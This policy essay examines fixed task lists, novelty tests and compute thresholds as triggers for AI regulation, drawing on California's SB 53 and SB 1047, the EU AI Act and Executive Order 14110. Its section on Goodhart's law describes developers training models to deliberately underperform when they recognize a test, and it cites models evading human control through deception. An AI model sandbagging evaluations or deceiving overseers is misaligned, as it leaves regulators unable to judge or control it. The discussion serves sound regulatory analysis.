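# Fixed Task Lists and Novelty Tests as Triggers for AI Regulation

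## What a regulatory trigger does and two ways to test for generality

Several governments place special duties on developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the think tank AEI, says they have transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in common. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three more proposals were before the US Congress in December 2026. The European Union's AI Act has a separate chapter on "general-purpose AI models".

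An AI law that covers only some models needs a trigger, which is the condition that determines which models it covers. In the regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compared, the trigger starts from the amount of computation used to train a model. Training computation is only indirect evidence of what a model can do, so some lawmakers and researchers have looked for a trigger that tests ability directly. One kind of test scores a model on a list of tasks fixed in advance. Another measures how well a model learns tasks it should not have seen before.

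### What happens on each side of the line

Thresholds of this sort are common outside AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group advising the state, defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" for comparing some quantity with a set value and applying more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labor law. A threshold spares small firms a burden they might not manage and lets a regulator concentrate on the few firms that matter most. Representative Scott Franklin gave a similar reason for a federal bill in July 2026, saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan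 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The drawback is that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because most risks rise gradually and a bank with $249 billion in assets is about as risky as one with $251 billion.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, shows how a regulatory trigger changes a developer's duties (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers a model once its training has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers below that threshold may report serious safety incidents to the state but do not have to. Developers above it must publish a transparency report before or at the release of each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments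 of the risks from using their models internally. The EU's AI Act also has two tiers, with documentation and copyright duties for all general-purpose models and extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

A trigger determines which developers a law covers, while a safety standard determines what those developers must do. SB 53 contains both, and they are easy to confuse because both involve thresholds. The figure of 10^26 operations is a trigger. The thresholds that large developers must set in their written plans, for deciding when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, are part of the standard. A test score could be used for either purpose. For example, a law could use a score of 60% on a virology exam to decide whether a developer is covered, or to decide whether a covered developer must add safeguards before release. A mistake in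 the trigger is usually worse than one in the standard, because a developer the law doesn't cover has no duty to look for the danger.

### Terms used in testing

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardized suite of data, tasks and success measures for evaluating performance. An example would be five hundred algebra problems with an answer key and a marking rule. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do competently, including tasks it was not built for. A model that can translate a contract, repair a program and plan a week of meals is more general than a chess engine.

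A fixed task list is a set of tasks or benchmarks named in advance. For example, a regulation might list ten professional exams and cover any model that passes eight of them. A novelty test measures how well a system learns something new by giving it tasks it should not have met before. An examiner might invent a board game, give the system the rules and a few sample moves, and see how well it plays. The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known attempt at such a test.

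Benchmarks commonly have two problems, saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer tells them apart, as when the four strongest models all get 98% or 99% of the algebra problems right. It is contaminated when a model was trained on test questions, answers or close imitations of them, for example because a developer copied a public web page containing the algebra problems and their key into its training data. Nguyen notes that with today's enormous training sets, it is often unclear how much the training data overlaps with the test, which makes scores hard to rely on.

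A compute threshold is a trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53, for example, sets it at 10^26.

### A toy example

Suppose a company writes ten programs that each do one task perfectly, and combines them into a system called the Bundle. Users type requests into a single text box, and the Bundle sends each request to the right program. The ten tasks happen to be the ones on a regulator's list, so the Bundle scores 100%. It fails completely on an eleventh task because none of its programs can do it. A second company builds a system called the Learner, which picks up new tasks quickly from instructions and a few examples. The Learner makes mistakes and scores 70% on the same list.

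The regulator wants to cover general systems. It first tries a list trigger with a cutoff of 80%, then a novelty trigger with a cutoff of 50% on a batch of new tasks. Suppose the Learner scores 60% on that batch.

| System | Ten listed tasks | Fresh tasks | List trigger (80%) | Novelty trigger (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle | 100% | 0% | Covered | Not covered |
| Learner | 70% | 60% | Not covered | Covered |

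The list trigger gets both cases wrong, and no cutoff can fix this, because it would have to be 70% or lower to cover the Learner and above 100% to leave out the Bundle. Adding the eleventh task to the list would not help for long, because the first company can write an eleventh program. The Bundle would then score 100% again and still fail a twelfth task.

The novelty trigger sorts the two correctly, but it also has limits. If the regulator publishes or reuses its tasks, they become another fixed list, and the Bundle's makers can write programs for them. The trigger also measures only generality. If one of the Bundle's ten programs could break into hospital networks, the Bundle would be dangerous without being general, and the novelty trigger would not cover it. A law meant to prevent break-ins should test for that ability directly.

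Real models are harder to sort than these two because nobody can look inside one and count the programs. A high score may come from broad ability, contamination, or shortcut learning. Nguyen illustrates shortcut learning with an image classifier that recognizes cows far more readily on grass than on a beach because it learned the background along with the animal. Still, the Bundle is an extreme case. As long as nobody builds a system with the list in mind, a score on ten varied tasks is a reasonable indication of what the system can do on a hundred others. A law based on those ten tasks makes the score less reliable, because it gives developers a reason to focus on them in particular.

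### Five questions for any trigger

A test's suitability as a legal trigger depends on whether it catches the right models, whether it misses any, whether a developer can game it, how long it stays valid, and whether a developer can know beforehand that it applies.

Most of these questions have a basis in general legal principle. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and good legislative practice. A definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. The first two are the questions about catching and missing. A definition that covers too much violates proportionality, the principle that a rule should go no further than its purpose needs, while one that covers too little makes the rule ineffective. A general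 benchmark can cover too little even when it works as designed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which itself defines the frontier by benchmark performance, warns that some systems might have dangerous abilities in certain areas while scoring poorly on general tests.

Flexibility corresponds to how long a trigger stays useful. A fixed task list can stop being useful through saturation, and a novelty test stops being useful when its tasks leak.

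The question about advance knowledge comes from the principle of legal certainty. The EU's Court of Justice, as Schuett quotes it, requires that people be able "to know precisely the extent of the obligations which are imposed on them." Tests of ability make this harder because a developer can estimate its training computation before training begins but can't run a benchmark until it has a model. The California report points out that a duty about how to handle training data is of little use if the developer learns that it was covered only after training on the data. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions, to consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

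Whether a test is practicable also depends on how much effort it takes to run. Schuett dismisses the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, partly because courts could not run one every time they had to decide whether the law applied. A novelty test that needs a new batch of invented tasks for every model faces a similar objection, though a specialist agency, unlike a court, could manage it.

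Schuett's list leaves out gaming, though Schuett does not claim it is complete. Gaming may be the hardest of the five for a trigger based on test scores.

### Goodhart's law and the reversed incentive

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* applies it to legal definitions that rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what lawmakers care about. The more layers of proxy a definition has, the more easily it drifts from its purpose. A benchmark trigger has at least two layers, since the score stands in for ability and ability stands in for risk.

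In ordinary AI research, developers advertise high benchmark scores. This gives them reason to train on material that resembles the test, choose settings that raise the score and report the best run, so scores rise faster than the abilities they are meant to measure.

A regulatory trigger can reverse the incentive to score well, because a developer near the threshold may prefer a low score once a high one brings audits, reports and possible fines. The developer can lower the score by running the test with poor elicitation, meaning weak prompts, few tools and a single attempt where several would have helped. It can also leave the listed tasks out of training while improving everything else, or train the model to do badly on purpose when it recognizes the test, which is the clearest form of strategic underperformance.

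The usual precautions mostly guard against inflated scores. A private test set, which the examiner keeps from developers and the public, stops developers from training a model on the answers, but it does much less to expose deliberate underperformance. Contamination, the leak of test material into training data, also matters differently for a trigger. The inflated score that would overstate progress on a research benchmark could instead subject a model to regulation it might not warrant, which is probably less dangerous than missing a model that should be regulated.

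*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest documented precedent, EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to another technique, using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, which also gave them genetically altered crops with traits they could sell. The law did not cover these crops, although they may carry comparable or greater risks. The analogy is inexact because the seed producers changed their method, while an AI developer might change only its test results, which would be cheaper.

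However, a company that tells customers its model is the best in the world will have trouble convincing a regulator that the same model is mediocre. This helps most when customers also follow the results of the legal test and someone other than the developer runs it. The California report mentions an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it covered them, and many concluded that it did not.

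### The case against generality as a target

Wang and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even to a test that nobody could game. They argue that generality makes these models a poor regulatory target. They contrast them with older, narrower programs that screen job applicants, score borrowers or vet tenants. Those programs all help somebody make a decision about a person, so they share dangers such as discrimination and a lack of explanation, and one set of rules can address them together. A general-purpose model has no such common function. The same model may write children's stories, where the worry is unsuitable content, draft legal documents, where it is invented citations, and repair code, where it is security holes. Each of these worries has its own body of law and its own experts.

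A rule aimed at the model therefore has to ignore the details that make any particular use risky. It has to rely on technical properties such as size and training computation, which are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules broad in scope but shallow in substance. They also criticize capability tests, because they think the link between benchmark results and performance on real tasks is often tenuous. They would have regulators focus on uses and consequences. Schuett expected any legal definition of general intelligence to be too vague to meet the six requirements, and suggested that lawmakers name narrower abilities, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly.

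A law must still draw a line somewhere. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that if a rule about "frontier models" left the term undefined, some companies would comply when they didn't have to and others would break the rule. Rules about uses need boundaries as well, since somebody has to decide what counts as a hiring tool. And if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, punishing the misuse afterwards would be too late. Wang and colleagues accept this, and allow technical triggers as a last resort on three conditions: rules about uses are impractical for the risk; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

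The reply shows that a line is necessary, but not that generality is the right basis for drawing it, so on that point the objection still largely holds. However good the test, a generality score is weak evidence about any particular harm. It is better evidence that a model may have abilities its developer has not yet found, which is a reason to require closer examination. How much error is acceptable in a trigger therefore depends on the duty it imposes. Flagging a harmless model by mistake means some extra time and paperwork for its developer if the duty is only further testing and a report, but it keeps a useful product off the market if the trigger blocks release.

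## Proposals to count tasks for the EU AI Act, and the definition it adopted

In April 2022, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, Nicolas Moës of the policy group The Future Society proposed two definitions of a general-purpose AI system. The one Moës preferred would cover any system that scored above x%, a threshold left open, on a standardized EU suite of generality tests run by a "European Benchmarking Institute". The other, meant as a temporary measure, would cover any system that one could reasonably expect to do, without substantial modification, a broad range of tasks (say, ten or more) from an official EU list. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) presents both definitions alongside five others from the same debate.

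Both of Moës's definitions depend on a fixed task list. The test needs a finished model, but a developer could apply the temporary definition while still planning, by judging which tasks on the list the system would probably manage.

The debate arose because the first draft of the Act, from 2021, judged each AI system's risk by its purpose, and a system like ChatGPT has no fixed purpose. EU governments tried to fill the gap in December 2022 with a definition covering systems intended by their providers to perform "generally applicable functions" such as translation or image recognition. Uuk and colleagues thought this might cover even linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of European start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft, and another 13% were unsure.

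### Four approaches to recognizing generality

Uuk and colleagues wanted a method that regulators and companies could apply fairly easily, that worked for images, speech and robots as well as text, and that would still work as the technology changed. They compared four approaches, which they called quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence.

The quantity approach counts the distinct tasks a system can do, as in Moës's temporary definition. It is easy to state, and several lists of tasks already exist. But products and technologies keep creating new tasks, so the EU would need specialists to keep the list current. Counting tasks also ignores how well the system does them. A basic autocomplete program could in theory write a complex report by suggesting one word after another, but the report would be terrible.

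The performance approach deals with that by measuring how well a system does each task, usually with benchmarks. Moës's preferred definition takes this approach. Benchmarks already exist for many tasks, and developers will keep running them to compare themselves with competitors. Choosing among them is difficult because many go unused and some measure their targets in misleading ways. Regulators would also have to agree on a satisfactory score for each task. Uuk and colleagues also warn that developers might deliberately keep the number of tasks below the threshold or have their systems do badly on the standardized tests.

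Adaptability is how easily a system can take on a new task. A user may prompt the system with a few examples or none, or a developer may fine-tune it, which means training it further on new material. Testing for adaptability works for many kinds of AI, and it can reveal generality that isn't apparent from a product's label. AI Dungeon was a fantasy role-playing game built on the language model GPT-3, but players found prompts that got the model to do things unrelated to the game, which a narrow system could not have done. However, Uuk and colleagues caution that some systems without a fixed purpose can't pick up new tasks this way. Contamination is a problem here too, because a system that succeeds after two examples may already have been familiar with the task instead of learning it quickly.

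Emergence refers to abilities that appear as developers increase a model's size, training data or computation. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) may do tasks that a similar model with one billion cannot. Emergence matters to a regulator because a model may have abilities that its developer has not discovered. But it has serious drawbacks as a legal criterion, because nobody can reliably predict which systems will show it, most of the evidence comes from language models, and failing to observe it proves little. Uuk and colleagues conclude that emergence is "not an ideal determinant".

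Quantity and performance are therefore list-based approaches, while adaptability is the basis of a novelty test. Emergence also concerns the unexpected, but it doesn't supply its own test, because an examiner looking for unplanned abilities must still either take tasks from a list or invent them.

Uuk and colleagues recommended that a system count as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches. That would make the rule harder to evade, since a developer would have to stay under all four thresholds. But a system wrongly flagged by just one approach would also count as general-purpose. The Bundle, the imaginary set of ten single-task programs described earlier, would qualify on quantity alone. Uuk and colleagues wanted to exclude narrow systems and said the approaches work best together, but they didn't explain how to reconcile this with a rule that passing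 any one threshold is enough.

### What counts as one task

A threshold of ten tasks can be applied only after someone decides what counts as a single task. Uuk and colleagues offered several existing lists as options. O*NET, a US database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements. It also lists about 300 "intermediate work activities", broader groupings such as analyzing data or coaching. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, including working out whether a random logical formula is true and finding the legal moves in a chess position.

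Ten tasks would be 4.7% of BIG-bench, 3.3% of the work activities and 0.05% of the task statements. There are about 65 task statements for each work activity, so a system that had mastered every task in one average activity could pass a ten-task threshold more than six times over if the regulator counted task statements, but would score only one if it counted work activities. Another candidate, the framework in Stanford's *AI Index*, has only seven broad headings, such as language and speech, so the regulator would have to count its subheadings instead.

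A more serious problem is that lists divide some kinds of work more finely than others. Uuk and colleagues point out that O*NET has separate entries for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them. Suppose a law covers any system that can do ten listed tasks. One system, the Drafter, can only write about economic policy, but it can recommend, advise on, explain and summarize policies on taxes, trade and pensions. If each combination has its own entry, the Drafter can do twelve tasks. Another system, the Assistant, does eight unrelated jobs, including reading X-rays, repairing programs and translating contracts, but each is a single entry. The law would therefore cover the Drafter and not the Assistant.

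| How the list divides writing about economic policy | Drafter's tasks | Assistant's tasks | Covered at ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By activity and subject | 12 | 8 | Drafter only |
| By activity | 4 | 8 | Neither |
| Not at all | 1 | 8 | Neither |

The Drafter's task count drops from twelve to one across the lists, although its abilities stay the same. On the first list, no threshold works, because any threshold low enough to cover the Assistant also covers the Drafter. On the other two lists, a threshold of eight would work. The people who write the list would therefore have more influence over the law's scope than the legislators who choose the threshold.

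A percentage, as in Moës's preferred definition, still depends on how the tasks are divided. If 60 of a suite's 100 tasks involve writing, a system that can only write gets 60%. If the examiners merge those 60 tasks into six, the suite has 46 tasks and the same system gets 13%. Uuk and colleagues suggested a general framework for telling tasks apart, which might also help with tasks nobody has listed yet. For the Act's definition, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* later proposed scoring a few underlying abilities instead of tasks.

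### The definition in the Act

Article 3(63) of the Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many different products. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The phrase "distinct tasks" resembles the quantity approach and the word "competently" resembles the performance approach, but the Act sets no official task list, minimum number of tasks or pass mark. Two of the proposals Uuk and colleagues collected also included the ability to do tasks for which the system had no specific training. Legislators left this out, so a developer does not have to assess whether its model can handle new tasks.

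The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, give some guidance on the definition. Recital 97 bases it on what a model can do, especially its generality, and notes that a model may reach the market as a download, through an online interface or as a physical copy. Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which the model learns from data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many purposes.

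Size is much easier to check than generality, but Recital 98 leaves open how much data is "a large amount" and whether a model with 900 million parameters counts as general-purpose. The Commission, which enforces these rules, had to settle these questions before the duties took effect in August 2025.

### The Commission's compute test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ruled out a precise list of tasks or capabilities as "not feasible" because models and their uses vary so much. Instead, the Commission chose an "indicative criterion" with two parts. A model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or can generate images or video from text. The Commission prioritized language because models can use it to communicate,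 store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output gives them such a wide range of abilities.

The figure of 10^23 comes from the billion parameters in Recital 98. For many language models, developers can estimate training computation as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

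Two of the Commission's examples show that the criterion only loosely matches Recital 98's one billion parameters. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used about 7.5 × 10^22 operations and falls below the threshold. A model with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, used about 1.3 × 10^23 and falls above it. Including the smaller model and not the larger one may be defensible, since a small model can gain a lot from more data, but the Commission does not report testing whether the smaller model was more general. It calls computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

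The Commission also set the threshold without basing it on a measurement of ability. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) recounts that the draft put out for consultation in April 2025 had a threshold of 10^22 and presumed that a model meeting the criterion was general-purpose unless its developer showed otherwise. Three months later, the Commission raised the threshold to 10^23 and treated meeting the criterion as an indication, rather than a presumption, that a model was general-purpose. It explained that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and nonprofits, which it did not think the Act should cover. This is a reasonable ground for moving a legal threshold, but it is a decision about whom to regulate and does not establish where generality begins.

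The criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech meets both parts of the criterion, because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The Commission treats models for sharpening images or generating music in the same way. A chess or weather model trained with as many operations does not meet the criterion, because it produces the wrong type of output. A model below the compute threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of distinct tasks.

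These exceptions prevent some absurd results, but they bring back the question the criterion was meant to avoid. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, complains that "significant generality" remains undefined. Transcription is clearly narrow, but the Drafter is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether writing about economic policy is one task or twelve. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

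The compute test is still practical for most developers. They know roughly how much computation they plan to use, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A mistake also has limited consequences at first, because the basic tier mostly requires documentation and a copyright policy. With a task list, every developer would have had to argue about what counts as a task, whereas the compute test limits that argument to unusual models.

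In a footnote, the Commission adds that it may later take benchmarks into account when deciding whether a model is general-purpose (the basic tier).

### Benchmarks and the presumption of high-impact capabilities

Benchmarks already have a legal role in the upper tier, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission says that this standard does not refer to any fixed level and expects it to change as models improve. A fixed score would therefore stop matching the definition as soon as the leading models improved.

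Article 51(1)(a) calls for an evaluation of high-impact capabilities with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". Article 51(2) presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Recital 111 describes this threshold as a starting point that benchmarks should supplement, and requires both to be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk, which is a demanding standard for any benchmark. The recital also acknowledges that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market, when a test before release can no longer help.

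The Commission can add new benchmarks to the rules through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Commission's research service, addresses how to choose them. According to the guidelines, only computation can trigger the duty to notify the Commission until a delegated act adds other criteria. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model that matched the best ones, the model would meet the wording of Article 51(1)(a), but the developer would not have to report it.

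Such a model might take less computation to build than it seems. One method is distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Under the guidelines, the developer counts the computation used to generate private training data but not the computation used to train the stronger model. If a company spends 5 × 10^25 operations training a large model and then 3 × 10^24 distilling it into a small one, the presumption covers the large model but not the small one, even if the small one is nearly as capable.

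The Commission can individually designate models below the threshold under Article 51(1)(b), on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size and quality of the training data, the types of input and output, and the number of users. The version of the annex adopted in 2024 also lists benchmarks, the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, and its adaptability to new, distinct tasks. The law therefore includes both task counting and novelty, as factors for officials to consider when judging a single model. Used this way, they need no cutoff, but developers can't predict the result.

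A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, which may be before training is finished. It can argue at the same time that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and support this with benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, with forecasts of them. This creates the reversed incentive described earlier, because a lower score helps the developer's case.

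The Commission has some protection against this. The developer carries the burden of proof and remains under the full duties while the Commission considers its arguments. The Commission strongly advises the developer to supply details of the model's size, training data and expected tools, which might make an implausibly low score stand out. It can withdraw its acceptance if the information turns out to be misleading. It also does not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption, since they reduce a risk without changing what the model is capable of. These measures would not reliably reveal a model that had learned to do badly on a test, but they make a low score insufficient by itself.

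### The rules in force in 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU also amended the Act that year, and it will take full effect in 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, still describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

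The scientific panel that can issue alerts met in person for the first time on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Its vice-chair is Moës, who had proposed a benchmark definition that the EU did not adopt. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter from that month in which The Future Society and other groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for computation and evaluation results. Computation is probably easier to check, because a training run leaves records of chips and hours, whereas a low test score may only mean that the testers made little effort to get a higher one.

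## The benchmark clause in California's SB 1047 and what replaced it

In 2024 California came close to making benchmark performance a direct trigger for regulation. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of "covered models" to guard against catastrophes such as biological attacks and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the definition that the state Senate passed in May 2024. A model was covered if it was trained either with more than 10^26 operations or with enough computation that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The bill measured performance by "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models.

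Wiener included the second part because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling the training computation every nine months. At that rate, a developer in 2027 could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using a sixteenth of the computation, or about 6 × 10^24 operations. The benchmark clause would cover the newer model even though it falls below the fixed threshold of 10^26.

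### What the clause left undefined

The clause named no benchmarks, set no scores and gave nobody the job of choosing them. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version with the same clause, the California Senate Judiciary Committee criticized the lack of clarity and asked who would determine which benchmarks counted. If the 2024 model scores 80% on a science exam and 55% on a programming test, and a new model scores 85% and 40%, whether the new model's performance is "similar or greater" depends on how much weight each test gets. Industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, also objected to the "undefined benchmarks", according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with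 Key Amendments* (2024).

Another problem was that the reference model may never have existed. The Judiciary Committee's analysis put the largest models of early 2024 at about 10^25 operations, and Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, knew of no model above 10^26 at the end of 2024. Developers would therefore have had to estimate a hypothetical model's scores from those of smaller models. Such estimates are unreliable, because training computation predicts a model's average error much better than its ability at particular tasks. The benchmarks in common use would also probably have changed by 2027, and no 2024 model would have had a score on the new ones unless somebody had kept it and tested it again.

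Under the version that the Judiciary Committee analyzed, a developer had to decide before training, when there was no finished model to test, whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities. If it couldn't, it had to put safeguards in place before training began, including a way to shut the model down. The phrase "could reasonably be expected" suited this timing because it relied on a forecast instead of a test result. It also gave some protection against deliberate underperformance, since a bad score on the finished model would not change what had been reasonable to expect beforehand. But a developer could not be sure that a court would later agree with its forecast.

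The clause was also still partly a compute test, because a model's expected performance had to be judged from the amount of computation used to train it. A small model distilled from a stronger one might match the 2024 standard even though nobody would expect this from its own training computation. Read literally, the clause would not cover that model.

### From a wider definition to a narrower one

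Wiener dropped the benchmark clause in June 2024. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports a concern that the clause would catch smaller and smaller models over time. It would have done so by design, since the standard stayed at the 2024 level while the computation needed to reach it fell. The underlying disagreement was over whether that level of ability would still be dangerous years later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) raises the possibility that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a catastrophe, but also that models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless and not be worth testing rigorously once much larger ones existed.

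The new definition covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this "the Big Flip". The May text had joined its two tests with "or", so the second test could only add models. The new text joined them with "and", so the second test could only remove them. Four imaginary models show the difference:

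| Model | Operations | Training cost | Matches the 2024 standard | May 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | 3 × 10^26 | $250 million | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient | 10^25 | $8 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| Bargain | 2 × 10^26 | $60 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| Minor | 10^24 | $1 million | No | Not covered | Not covered |

A threshold of 10^26 on its own would cover Giant and Bargain. The benchmark clause adds Efficient, while the cost floor removes Bargain.

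The cost floor made no immediate difference, because 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024. It would have mattered more as computation became cheaper. If p is the price of one operation, the final text covers models above

T = max(10^26, $100 million / p)

If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million at the start and prices halve every two years, then after three years $100 million buys about 2.8 × 10^26 operations, which becomes the threshold. Under the benchmark clause, the threshold would by then have fallen to about 6 × 10^24. The two definitions would start at the same threshold and differ by a factor of about 45 three years later.

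From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold of 10^26, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold of $100 million. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 would not have covered Efficient, because it cost only $8 million. The Assembly committee acknowledged that new legislation might be needed if cheap models turned out to be dangerous. It also saw an advantage in a fixed dollar amount, which assured small companies that the bill would not apply to them. A developer knows its training budget in advance but could only have guessed how its model would compare with the 2024 standard.

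The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he asked whether the threshold should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. The benchmark clause was the part of the definition closest to a test of what a model could do, though it would not have measured risk either.

### Executive Order 14110

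President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, had also used both ability and computation, but for different purposes. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* sets out the order's two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The first covered broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

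The second definition applied until the Commerce Department wrote detailed technical conditions. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences such as DNA.

The description set out which dangers the department should target, and the placeholder determined whether developers had to report. Developers did not have to decide what counted as a high level of performance, as they would have under SB 1047's benchmark clause. But a model below the placeholder's threshold was exempt from the reporting duties even if it fitted the description perfectly. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025.

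### The case for a compute threshold

Lawmakers keep returning to computation mainly because it is easy to measure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is the best available way to pick out models for closer scrutiny. More training computation generally makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if people misuse it or come to depend on it. Developers can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, and because that amount rises with cost, a high threshold spares small companies.

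Outsiders can also check how much computing went into training a model. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, according to Heim and Koessler, so reaching 10^26 would take about 10,000 such chips running for a year. A cloud provider could hardly overlook a job of that size, and could confirm the amount of computing without revealing how the model works.

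Heim and Koessler accept that computation is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk, so they would use it only as an initial filter. Developers of models above the threshold would notify the government and test their models, and the results would help decide which safeguards were necessary. They think tests of ability are better proxies but come too late and take too much work to serve as the initial filter.

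This is a good answer to the complaint that a compute threshold flags harmless models, because such a mistake does little damage. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models that use little computation, because they never reach the second stage and better tests there can't catch them.

### Efficiency, reasoning and risk

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that such misses will become common because better data, training methods and model designs can substitute for computation. For example, the language model Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also points out that governments never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that models far below those figures already produce toxic text and leak private data. Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which sells language models and stood to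 be affected by such rules.

The evidence on efficiency is strong, although comparing parameter counts somewhat overstates the gains, because a small model may have had more training data. The harms Hooker lists differ from the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent, so they show that a compute threshold is incomplete but not that it fails at its purpose. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the threshold's role as a first filter and that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust.

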